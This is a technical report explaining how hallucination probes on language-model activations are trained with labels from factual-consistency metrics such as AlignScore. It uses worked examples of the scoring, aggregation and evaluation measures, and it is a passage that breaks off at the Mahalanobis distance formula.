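# Factual-consistency metrics such as AlignScore as training labels for hallucination probes, and how reliable they are

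## What is a hallucination probe, and where do its labels come from?

A hallucination probe is a small supervised model that uses a large language model's internal activations to predict whether that model's output is a hallucination, meaning fluent text that is factually wrong or unsupported by the supplied material. The probe learns from hundreds to thousands of outputs labelled "hallucinated" or "good". In much of the research, an automatic metric assigns these labels, so the metric's errors enter the probe's training data. The metric is often AlignScore, a trained model that rates how well one text supports another on a scale from 0 to 1.

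### What a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) give the intuition for using these vectors, which is that the hidden states of hallucinated and factual responses tend to lie in different regions of the vector space, so a classifier can learn to separate them.

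Attention weights are another possible input. When the model computes a token's hidden state, it mixes in information from earlier tokens, and the attention weights record how much each earlier token contributes. Lookback Lens, a 2024 probe that Kang and colleagues describe, uses these weights to measure whether the model is drawing on the source text or on its own recent words. For each attention head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) it computes

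$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

where $A_{\text{context}}$ is the average attention weight on the input text and $A_{\text{new}}$ the average weight on newly generated tokens. With averages of 0.03 and 0.01 the ratio is 0.75. The ratios from all heads and layers, averaged over a stretch of text, form the vector that the probe gets. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) also trains a regression model on attention-based features, and other detectors take the probabilities that the language model assigned to its tokens.

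The simplest way to turn such a vector into a hallucination score is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the vector $\mathbf{h}$ by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the hidden state had only three numbers, (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), and training had produced the weights (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and the constant −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5, adding the constant gives 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73. The probe therefore gives this output a 73% probability of being hallucinated. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. A real linear probe on Llama 2-7B has 4,096 weights, far fewer than the model's seven billion parameters.

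In this report, "positive" means "hallucinated", so a high probe score indicates a likely hallucination, and a false positive is a good answer labeled as hallucinated. Some probes instead return the probability that a statement is true. Subtracting that probability from 1 converts it to the convention used here.

### SAPLMA, the early model for later probes

SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), which Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, uses the opposite convention. The first version appeared in April 2023, which is old for this field, but later hidden-state probes descend from SAPLMA and still use it as a baseline. It is slightly more elaborate than a linear probe, with a feedforward network that has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell write that they use only the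 language model's output for the final word of the statement. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), who reproduced the work in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, found in the code that the network receives the hidden state of the last token.

SAPLMA's labels took little work to produce, because the sentences were true or false by construction. Azaria and Mitchell used templates to write true sentences from tables of facts about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies, and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). ChatGPT generated the sentences for a sixth topic, general scientific facts, and two people checked them. Azaria and Mitchell ran the 6,084 sentences through two open models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7B, then trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the remaining one. Average accuracy at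 the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2-7B, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Results were weaker on text that a language model had written. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b generate 245 factual statements, and three human judges checked each one with web searches. The probe, trained on the template sentences, classified at most 64% of these statements correctly. Azaria and Mitchell raised this to 71% by using part of the set to choose a better cut-off. Servedio and colleagues closely reproduced both sets of results but criticised the training data, because template sentences may look nothing like what the model would write and the model may never have learned some true but obscure facts. They then built more realistic datasets, including one from the model's own answers to questions, but generalisation remained difficult.

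This is a strong reason to train a probe on outputs from the model it will monitor, but those outputs do not come with labels.

### From a question to a trained probe

One way to avoid this problem is to use question-answering datasets, which pair each question with a reference, the answer that the dataset counts as correct. A scorer can then label the model's answer by comparing it with the reference, without human help. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe the whole procedure in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, using the example of a model that sometimes answers "Paris" and sometimes "London" to the same question. The steps are as follows, with invented scores.

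1. The dataset supplies the question "What is the capital of France?" and the reference "Paris".
2. The language model generates an answer: "The capital of France is London."
3. The scorer compares the answer with the reference and returns a low score, say 0.03.
4. The researcher has chosen a cut-off, say 0.5. The score falls below it, so the answer gets the label 1, "hallucinated". Had the model answered "Paris", the score might have been 0.98 and the label 0.
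5. The researcher runs the question and answer through the language model and saves the hidden state of the last token.
6. After a few thousand rounds of this, there is a table of hidden states and labels, and the researcher fits the probe to it.
7. A user now asks something new, for which nobody has a reference. The language model answers, the probe takes the hidden state and returns, say, 0.88. The scorer plays no part in this step.

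The probe is meant for checking answers when no reference is available. A scorer that compares answers with references can't do this, but the probe needs only activations that the language model computes anyway.

Liu and colleagues used cruder ingredients than AlignScore. Their scorer for question answering was ROUGE-1, which counts the words that two texts share, and an answer with a score of at least 0.3 counted as correct. Their estimator was a random forest (an average over many decision trees) in place of a linear probe. They define the task in general terms as learning a function $g$ of the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ such that

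$$g(x, y) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[s(y, y_{\text{true}}) \mid x, y\right]$$

where $s$ is the scorer and $y_{\text{true}}$ the reference. What stands on the right is the expected score. Truth enters only through $s$, so if the scorer regularly marks down long answers, a perfect $g$ marks them down too. Some researchers omit the cut-off in step 4 and train on a continuous quality value, as *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) does with linear regression on features of the hidden states.

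### What it means for one text to support another

Word overlap is a poor guide to whether a context supports a claim. "Paris is the capital" and "Paris is not the capital" share almost every word but contradict each other. Most factual-consistency scorers therefore build on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one text, the premise, relates in meaning to another, the hypothesis. For a scorer, the premise is the context and the hypothesis is the claim being checked against it. There are three possible verdicts, which the following examples illustrate using the context "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903."

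- **Entailment**: the context makes the claim true. "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize."
- **Contradiction**: the context makes the claim false. "Marie Curie never won a Nobel Prize."
- **Neutral**: the context settles nothing either way. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw."

An NLI model returns probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction, which a scorer has to combine into one number. *FaithSCAN* (2026), a hallucination detector for answers to questions about images, adds the neutral and contradiction probabilities, so a neutral verdict counts against the answer just as a contradiction does. If the model gives 0.7 to entailment, 0.2 to neutral and 0.1 to contradiction, the hallucination probability is 0.3.

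The claim about Warsaw is true, though, and the context just omits it. An output is faithful if a given text supports all of its claims, and factually correct if none of its claims are false, whether or not the text mentions them. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) finds that when references are short, an answer can be factually correct but not faithful, because it can add true information that the reference lacks.

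### Why the labels are automatic

Human checking is the obvious alternative, but it takes a lot of work. Three people had to search the web for each of SAPLMA's 245 generated statements, and the resulting test set was too small to train much on. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, which compares detectors on shared tasks, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) set aside 1,000 training examples per dataset for the methods that need training. If three judges each spent five minutes on every answer, labeling one such set would take 250 hours in total.

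Annotators would also have to start again for the next model, because it writes different answers and, as Vashurin and colleagues point out, every free generation needs its own annotation. The activations can come from a different model than the answers do. Liu and colleagues showed that when the model that wrote the answers is closed, the hidden states of a second, open model can be used instead, sometimes with better results, though the labels must still be for the answers being assessed.

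An automatic scorer can label a thousand answers with little human labour, then do the same for the next model. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) describes scoring answers against human-verified references with consistency metrics as common practice. It calls the result weak supervision, meaning labels that take little effort to produce but are known to be imperfect. It uses BLEURT, a trained measure of how close a text is to a reference. *FaithSCAN* describes reliable supervision at scale as a central challenge for supervised detection, and Liu and colleagues list their method's dependence on labelled data as a limitation.

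### How researchers measure a probe

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one of two measures that recur in this literature. It is the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated output higher than a random good one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Suppose a probe scores two hallucinated answers at 0.9 and 0.4, and three good answers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three good scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The hallucinated answer therefore scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, giving an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83.

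AUROC requires yes/no labels, so someone has to choose a cut-off when the labels come from a continuous metric. Vashurin and colleagues argue that this choice has been quite arbitrary and makes results from different works incomparable. They prefer the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which uses the continuous quality score directly.

PRR models a practical use of detectors called selective generation: the system delivers the answers it is confident about and withholds the rest, perhaps passing them to a human. A useful detector withholds the bad ones, so the average quality of what remains should rise as the system rejects more. Plotting that average against the share of rejected answers gives a rejection curve, and PRR compares the areas under three such curves:

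$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unc}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{rnd}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{rnd}}}$$

The subscript "unc" stands for the detector under test, "rnd" for random rejection and "oracle" for an ideal detector that always rejects the worst remaining answer. Take four answers with quality scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.0. The detector correctly finds the 0.0 most suspicious, but then ranks the 0.8 as more suspicious than the 0.2. The average quality of the remaining answers is:

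| Answers rejected | Oracle | Detector | Random (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean of column | 0.767 | 0.692 | 0.500 |

If we approximate the area by the column mean, PRR is (0.692 − 0.500) / (0.767 − 0.500), or about 0.72. PRR is negative for a detector that does worse than random rejection, as several do in the tables of Vashurin and colleagues. Definitions vary somewhat. For example, *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) replaces rejected answers with perfect ones instead of dropping them. The paper uses AlignScore as the quality score, so the same metric is used to label training data in some studies and to evaluate detectors in others.

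By these measures, supervised probes do well on the kind of text they were trained on. Kang and colleagues tested detectors on Llama-3 8B with 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The supervised probe SAPLMA reached an AUROC of 0.850 and a PRR of 0.726. Semantic entropy, an unsupervised method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.799 and 0.652. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) also reports that supervised detectors greatly outperform unsupervised ones on the kind of text they were trained on, and that attention features work much better than hidden states. Long answers are harder to judge, and when Kang and colleagues tested generated biographies, SAPLMA's AUROC fell to 0.651, below the 0.698 they got by asking the language model how confident it was.

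## How does AlignScore compute a score?

AlignScore combines an aggregation rule from an earlier scorer with a model trained on a much wider range of data. *AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a claim as consistent if the context contains all of its information and doesn't contradict it.

### Earlier scorers

The simplest check uses a named-entity recogniser (a program that finds people, places and organisations in a text) to list the entities in the claim, and counts any that are missing from the context as errors. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) gives the example of a news summary that mentions Hampshire when the article never does. Checking names makes sense because *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) reports that summarisation errors most often involve entity names,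 numbers and pronouns. But comparing names doesn't show who did what. If the context is "The Knicks beat the Rockets", the claim "The Rockets beat the Knicks" passes because it contains no new names.

Question-based scorers check more than names. They rest on the idea that asking the same questions of a text and a faithful summary of it should produce similar answers. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) turned this idea into a metric in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) divides the process into four steps. Given the claim "The Knicks beat the Bucks", the scorer selects a noun phrase ("the Bucks"), and one model writes a question with that phrase as its answer ("Who did the Knicks beat?"). A second model answers the question from the context ("the Rockets"), and a third rates how well the two answers match,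 here 0.20. QAFactEval drops questions that the claim itself can't answer, gives 0 to those that the context can't answer, and averages the remaining scores, including the zeros. A mistake at any step changes the score. Fabbri and colleagues show a correct summary, "The band will perform two shows", that gets 0 because the second model wrongly judged the question unanswerable.

Entailment-based scorers apply an NLI model directly. Early attempts used the whole document as the premise and did little better than guessing, partly because NLI training data consist mostly of single sentences. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an NLI model assigns a whole summary an entailment probability of 0.91, even though the document does not support the summary's last sentence. Its method scores every document sentence against every summary sentence, keeps the highest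 score for each summary sentence, and averages these maxima. In the example, the maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. A second version, SummaC-Conv, replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the whole distribution of scores, because a single extreme value may be noise. AlignScore keeps the simpler rule of averaging the maxima but replaces the NLI model.

### The encoder and its three outputs

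AlignScore uses RoBERTa, a text encoder from 2019, with further training. An encoder converts text into vectors and doesn't generate text. It takes a piece of context and a sentence from the claim as one input, so its attention layers can compare the words of the two, and it condenses the pair into a single vector. Zha and colleagues provide two sizes, with 125 million and 355 million parameters. The larger is about a twentieth the size of Llama 2-7B.

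The training data carry three kinds of label, so the encoder has three output layers, or heads:

- The **binary** head gives probabilities for "aligned" and "not aligned".
- The **three-way** head gives probabilities for "aligned", "contradict" and "neutral", which correspond to the three NLI verdicts.
- The **regression** head gives a single number, for datasets in which people rated similarity on a scale.

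By default, AlignScore uses the three-way head. Suppose it produces the raw values 3.0 for "aligned", −1.0 for "contradict" and 0.5 for "neutral". The softmax function raises *e* to each value, giving about 20.1, 0.37 and 1.65, and divides each result by their sum, 22.1. The probabilities are then 0.91, 0.02 and 0.07, and AlignScore keeps only the 0.91. The split of the remaining 0.09 between "contradict" and "neutral" doesn't affect the score.

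The line between contradiction and neutral can be hard to draw. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a sequel, applies the same definition of alignment to a wider set of tasks with a model named ALIGN. It treats "I have been in Europe" as a contradiction of the context "I have been in Kentucky, Kirby", which is debatable, since the same person could have been to both places. Under AlignScore's default setting, the claim should score low whether it is labeled a contradiction or neutral.

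During training, all three heads share the encoder. ALIGN's training loss is the weighted sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{3-way}}}{\log 3} + \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{binary}}}{\log 2} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{regression}}$$

The first two terms are cross-entropies, which grow as the model assigns less probability to the correct label, and the third is a mean squared error. A model that spreads its probability evenly over *k* classes has a cross-entropy of log *k*, so dividing by log *k* puts the two classification losses on a common scale, where 1 corresponds to uninformed guessing. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.generation_metrics.alignscore_utils*, a public adaptation of the AlignScore code, uses the same divisors and also adds a half-weighted loss for predicting masked words.

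### Seven tasks in one format

NLI datasets cover a limited range of texts, and Zha and colleagues argue that models trained only on them perform poorly across domains. AlignScore's training data come from seven tasks, with each example converted into a context-claim pair. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), which retrains the metric on a smaller, cleaned dataset, lists the seven tasks. The table shows how the conversion works in ALIGN, which uses all seven and adds an eighth, working out what a pronoun refers to.

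| Task | Context | Claim | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Premise | Hypothesis | Three-way |
| Fact verification | Evidence | Statement to check | Three-way |
| Paraphrase detection | One sentence | The other sentence | Binary |
| Semantic textual similarity | One sentence | The other sentence | Regression |
| Question answering | Passage | Question with a candidate answer | Binary |
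| Information retrieval | Candidate document | Search query | Binary |
| Summarisation | Document | Summary | Binary |

AlignScore trains on up to 500,000 pairs from each of about 30 datasets, 4.7 million in total. The limit keeps a few large datasets from dominating. MS MARCO, a retrieval dataset, has 5 million pairs in ALIGN's converted data, more than AlignScore's whole training set. According to Wang and colleagues, training takes five days on eight V100 GPUs.

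Some evidence suggests that the variety helps. Zha and colleagues trained the smaller version of ALIGN on NLI data alone, then added the other tasks in stages. The model's average result across six types of task rose from 64.0 to 82.5. But the tests came from the same datasets as the training data, so adding question-answering data, for example, would naturally improve results on question answering. The NLI result rose only from 69.0 to 70.9.

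The type of label also determines which head learns from a pair. In LM-Polygraph's code, a pair with a binary label adds nothing to the three-way loss. Only five of ALIGN's 28 datasets have three-way labels, and with the limit applied they supply about 1.6 million of its 5.9 million pairs. If AlignScore divides its labels in the same way, the three-way head, which produces the default score, learns from NLI and fact-verification data, and question-answering data affect that score only through the shared encoder.

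### Making claims and wrong answers from questions

Question-answering datasets need more conversion than the others because a question and a short answer don't form a statement. AlignScore uses a pretrained text-to-text model to rewrite the two as a statement. For example, "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Physics?" and "1903" might become "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903." The passage that accompanies the question becomes the context, and the passage and statement together get the label "aligned". In ALIGN, Zha and colleagues skip the rewriting and join the question and answer into one text.

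Training also requires claims that the context doesn't support. Multiple-choice datasets already contain wrong options, but many others have only the correct answer. For these, AlignScore generates wrong answers with T5, another pretrained text-to-text model:

1. Remove the correct answer from the passage, leaving "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in ____."
2. Have T5 answer the question from this incomplete passage. It might produce "1911".
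3. Turn the question and the new answer into the claim "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911."
4. Pair this claim with the original, complete passage and label it "not aligned".

The result is a plausible error of the right type, such as one year in place of another, which is harder to detect than a random word. But the procedure works only if T5's answer is wrong, and T5 may well produce the right one using the rest of the passage or what it learned in training.

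ALIGN's training data also include other synthetic examples. Zha and colleagues make correct paraphrases by translating Wikipedia sentences into another language and back, and incorrect ones by masking a quarter of the tokens at random and having a small language model fill the gaps. When they removed all of the synthetic data, ALIGN's average result rose slightly, from 82.5 to 82.9, which they suggest may be due to the quality of these data.

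### From pair scores to one score

RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, too few for many source documents. AlignScore therefore splits the context into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the claim into sentences, then scores each sentence against each chunk. If the context has $M$ chunks $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and the claim has $N$ sentences $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the score is

$$\text{AlignScore}(x, y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{1 \le i \le M} \; p_{\text{aligned}}(x_i, y_j)$$

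where $p_{\text{aligned}}$ is the "aligned" probability from the three-way head. For each sentence, the maximum picks out the chunk that supports it best. The average then combines the sentences. This is the SummaC rule with chunks in place of single document sentences.

For example, a long biography of Marie Curie might be split into two chunks, the first about her childhood and the second about her research. The claim has three sentences, and nothing in the biography supports the last one. The scores in this example are invented.

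| Sentence in the claim | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Marie Curie played the violin. | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The score is (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.65. Taking the maximum over chunks is essential here because nothing in the childhood chunk could support the sentence about the prize. Averaging over chunks instead would lower that sentence's score to 0.525 and the whole claim's score to about 0.38.

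LM-Polygraph's code only roughly follows the 350-token chunk size, because it counts words instead of tokens and keeps sentences whole. It divides the number of words in the context by 350, rounds down and adds 1. It then divides the number of sentences by that result and rounds down to get the number of sentences per chunk. A context of 800 words and 40 sentences gives 3 in the first step and 13 sentences per chunk in the second. This produces three full chunks and a fourth that contains only the last sentence, separated from the sentences before it and whatever its pronouns refer to there.

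A chunk with unusually long sentences can still exceed RoBERTa's limit, since a word often takes more than one token. The code then normally cuts off the end of the chunk and leaves the claim sentence intact, so any evidence in the part it cuts is lost. A context of fewer than 350 words stays in one piece, so each claim sentence has only one score and the maximum has no effect. For a reference of a sentence or two, the final score is therefore just the average of the claim sentences' scores.

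Sentence splitting is another small source of variation. Zha and colleagues specify the spaCy software library in their instructions, whereas LM-Polygraph uses NLTK. If only one library splits a sentence at an abbreviation, $N$ changes and so does the average.

AlignScore runs a separate calculation for each sentence-chunk pair, so a ten-sentence claim and a four-chunk context require 40. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 0.18 seconds per example on a sample of summarisation data, using one graphics processor. At that rate, a thousand answers would take three minutes.

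### What the average hides

With the 0.5 cut-off from the earlier labelling example, the Curie claim's score of 0.65 gives it the label "good", even though a third of it is invented. This is a false negative, although the encoder correctly gave the violin sentence a low score. If that sentence had been the whole answer, it would have scored 0.15 and been labelled "hallucinated".

If supported sentences score close to 1 and unsupported ones close to 0, a claim with $k$ unsupported sentences out of $N$ scores about $1 - k/N$. It passes a cut-off of 0.5 as long as fewer than half of its sentences are unsupported. For example, a ten-sentence biography with four unsupported sentences scores about 0.6 and passes.

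Raising the cut-off helps less as answers get longer. If supported sentences score 0.9 and unsupported ones 0.1, one unsupported sentence lowers the score of a three-sentence answer from 0.90 to 0.63, but that of a ten-sentence answer only to 0.82. A cut-off of 0.8 would catch the error only in the short answer. A cut-off of 0.85 would catch both, but it would also flag a fully supported answer if the encoder scored its sentences slightly too low.

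The obvious alternative is the lowest sentence score, which would give the Curie claim 0.15. In their work on ALIGN, Zha and colleagues compared this rule with the average, which agreed better with human annotations overall. They suspect that averaging removes some of the encoder's noise, while the minimum becomes less accurate when the encoder scores a sentence too low. For example, if nine sentences score 0.9 and a tenth, equally well supported, gets 0.3 by mistake, the minimum is 0.3 but the average is 0.84. The average is reasonable for rating a text's consistency on a scale, but less suited to how many researchers use it, as a yes/no label that is supposed to mean "contains no hallucination".

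### What the maximum hides

Taking the maximum also causes errors, because each sentence's score comes from only one chunk. Suppose the claim puts two facts into one sentence: "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903." The first chunk supports only the birthplace and the second only the prize, so the pair scores might be 0.30 and 0.35. The claim then scores 0.35 and gets the label "hallucinated", which is a false positive. In the table, the same facts scored 0.95 and 0.85 as separate sentences, which would average 0.90.

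Summaries often combine facts in this way. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* notes that one summary sentence may paraphrase several fragments of the source, and Laban and colleagues acknowledge that SummaC has the same problem, which they call "sentence fusion". AlignScore's longer chunks should reduce the problem because facts a few sentences apart usually fall into the same chunk.

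Longer chunks are harder for the model to handle. Laban and colleagues tested SummaC's simpler version with an NLI model trained on MNLI, a standard NLI dataset. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries) was 56.4% with whole texts and 70.3% with single sentences. When the NLI model was also trained on VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset with closely matched true and false claims, balanced accuracy was 72.1% with either whole texts or single sentences. So shorter pieces are not always better, and how well a model handles long ones seems to depend on its training. AlignScore's training data include VitaminC and many passages longer than a sentence.

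Because only the highest score counts, a contradiction elsewhere in the context has no effect. If a news article reports that a minister has resigned and corrects this 500 words later, the claim "The minister has resigned" can get a high score from the first chunk, even though it should fail under AlignScore's definition of consistency.

Long contexts also make a chance match more likely. Suppose each irrelevant chunk has a 5% chance of wrongly scoring above 0.5 for an unsupported sentence, independently of the other chunks. With ten chunks, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since the encoder may make the same error on a misleading sentence whichever chunk it is compared with, but adding chunks never lowers the maximum score.

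Splitting the claim into sentences can also lose information. Zha and colleagues list this as a limitation of ALIGN, which assumes that sentences are self-contained even when they depend on each other. For example, in the claim "Irène Joliot-Curie was a French chemist. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903," the second sentence is false because "she" refers to Irène, and her mother, Marie Curie, won that prize. But AlignScore scores that sentence alone, so a biography of Marie Curie would appear to support it.

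## How are the scores turned into training targets for probes?

AlignScore returns one number for a pair of texts, but a probe needs a target for each answer or token it learns from. A researcher therefore has to choose which texts serve as the context and the claim, whether to convert the score to a yes/no label, and whether the target describes a whole answer or a single token. If two studies make these choices differently, their probes learn to predict different properties, even though both use AlignScore.

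### Source document or reference

Some tasks come with a document that the output should follow. NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration*, a documentation page for NeMo Guardrails (a toolkit that adds safety checks to language-model applications), describes how to score such output with AlignScore, using the application's knowledge base as the context and the model's response as the claim. NVIDIA uses the score to check responses while the application runs, not to train a probe. This is practical because the knowledge base is already available and a check takes about 45 milliseconds with the scorer in memory, or 220 through a separate web service. The same setup could supply training labels for faithfulness to a source.

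A trivia question has no source document, so the model's answer is compared with a reference answer instead. *FaithSCAN* also labels answers by comparing them with reference answers, but its questions are about images.

Summarisation datasets supply both an article and a human-written reference summary. A generated summary can be scored against either, and the choice changes what the label means. If the generated summary mentions a minor detail that is in the article but not in the reference, that sentence is faithful to the article but unsupported by the reference. Vashurin and colleagues define the quality score in their benchmark as a function of the output and the reference.

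### Which text is the claim?

AlignScore's result depends on which of the two texts is treated as the claim, because a detailed sentence can support a vaguer one but not the other way round. The claim is usually the model's output. By default, however, LM-Polygraph, the software library on which Vashurin and colleagues built their benchmark, treats the output as the text the claim is checked against.

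In LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.generation_metrics.alignscore*, the parameter `target_is_claims` defaults to True. "Target" means the reference, so by default the code puts the reference in the claim slot and the model's answer in the context slot. An older release of LM-Polygraph has the same default.

The table shows the effect for the reference "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903." It assumes an ideal encoder that gives 1 to every supported sentence and 0 to all others.

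| Model's answer | Reference is the claim (default) | Answer is the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | 1 | 1 |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | 1 | 0.5 |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. Marie Curie was born in Vienna. | 1 | 0.5 |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize. | 0 | 1 |

By default, the reference is the claim, and the score measures whether the answer contains the information in the reference. The false sentence about Vienna doesn't lower the score, so that answer is labeled "good", a false negative. The vague last answer is labeled "hallucinated" although nothing in it is false. With the answer as the claim, the score measures whether the reference contains the information in the answer. The false sentence about Vienna now lowers the score, but the true one about Warsaw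 lowers it by the same amount. Neither direction distinguishes the true addition from the false one, because the reference doesn't mention her birthplace.

The default also makes AlignScore average over the reference's sentences, because it splits the reference into sentences and the answer into chunks. If the reference is one sentence and the answer is shorter than 350 words, AlignScore scores only one pair. An answer with one correct sentence and nine invented ones can then score as high as the correct sentence alone. If the answer were the claim, an ideal encoder would give it a score of 0.1.

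The default of using the reference as the claim makes sense because many references are fragments such as "1903". If that were the context, it could hardly support the answer "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903", and a fully correct answer would fail for being a complete sentence. When the reference is the claim, the answer's extra words do no harm. But a bare "1903" is an odd claim to give to AlignScore, since Zha and colleagues rewrote questions and short answers as statements before training on them. LM-Polygraph's code passes on the reference unchanged, without the question.

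A second parameter, `source_as_target`, replaces the reference with the input text so that a summary can be compared with its article. It is off by default. When it is switched on, the target is still treated as the claim, so the article becomes the claim and the summary becomes the context. The score is then roughly the share of the article's sentences that the summary supports. If a two-sentence summary supports three sentences of a 40-sentence article, an ideal encoder gives it 3/40, or about 0.08, even if the summary contains no errors. To check the summary against the article, the user must also set `target_is_claims` to False.

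Another option, `source_ignore_regex`, takes a search pattern that separates the article from the rest of the prompt. Despite its name, it keeps the text that the pattern captures and discards the rest. If these settings are wrong, the library may still return a number between 0 and 1 without an error message, and a researcher who never looks at individual examples may not notice.

### A cut-off or a continuous target

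A researcher can convert a score $s$ into a yes/no label, as in the earlier Paris example, or keep it as a number, for example as $1 - s$, or as $-s$ when only the order matters. With a cut-off of 0.5, answers that score 0.48 and 0.52 get opposite labels, while answers that score 0.52 and 0.98 get the same label. A continuous target preserves how far apart the scores are, but it also preserves differences unrelated to correctness. If two fully correct answers score 0.85 and 0.95 because of their wording, the probe learns to predict that difference too.

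*Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) includes a probe trained in both ways. The score here is an uncertainty estimate that requires 16 additional sampled answers per question, and the probe learns to predict it from a single hidden state, that of the answer's second-to-last token. One version of the probe trains on the score cut at 0.5, the other on the raw score as a "soft label". Both use logistic regression, the linear probe described earlier, which normally expects labels of 0 or 1. Its loss for one example is

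$$-\left[\,q \log p + (1 - q)\log(1 - p)\,\right]$$

where $p$ is the probe's output and $q$ the label. Nothing in this formula requires $q$ to be 0 or 1. With $q = 0.4$, the example counts as 40% of a hallucinated answer and 60% of a good one, and the loss is lowest at $p = 0.4$.

*Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, a paper from June 2026, turns the BLEURT similarity between the model's answer and the reference into both a binary label and a grade. Answers scoring above 0.5 count as relatively faithful and those below as hallucinated, a convention taken from earlier work. For training, Yang, Zhang and colleagues multiply the score by 10, round down and keep the result between 1 and 10, so a similarity of 0.87 becomes 8 and a similarity of 0.04 becomes 1. They also add the reference itself as an example with a grade of 10. Their detector is a language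 model that reads the question and answer, chooses and weights its own criteria, and gives a grade from 1 to 10. Reinforcement learning rewards it for grades close to the BLEURT ones. It doesn't use hidden states, so it isn't a probe in the sense used here, but a probe could be trained on the same targets. Either detector would learn to approximate similarity to a reference that isn't in its input.

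*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes two other probes, KEEN and HALLUCANA, that use regression to predict a different continuous score, FActScore. FActScore is the share of a text's individual facts that a knowledge source supports, so the target for a biography with 18 supported facts out of 20 is 0.9.

### SATRMD: distance from good answers

SATRMD (supervised average token-level relative Mahalanobis distance) uses AlignScore as both a cut-off and a continuous target. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues introduced it in February 2025 in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. The method treats a token as suspicious if its hidden state lies far from those of tokens in good answers.

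Ordinary distance is a poor measure of "far", because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$d(\mathbf{h}) = (\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\, \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\, (\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

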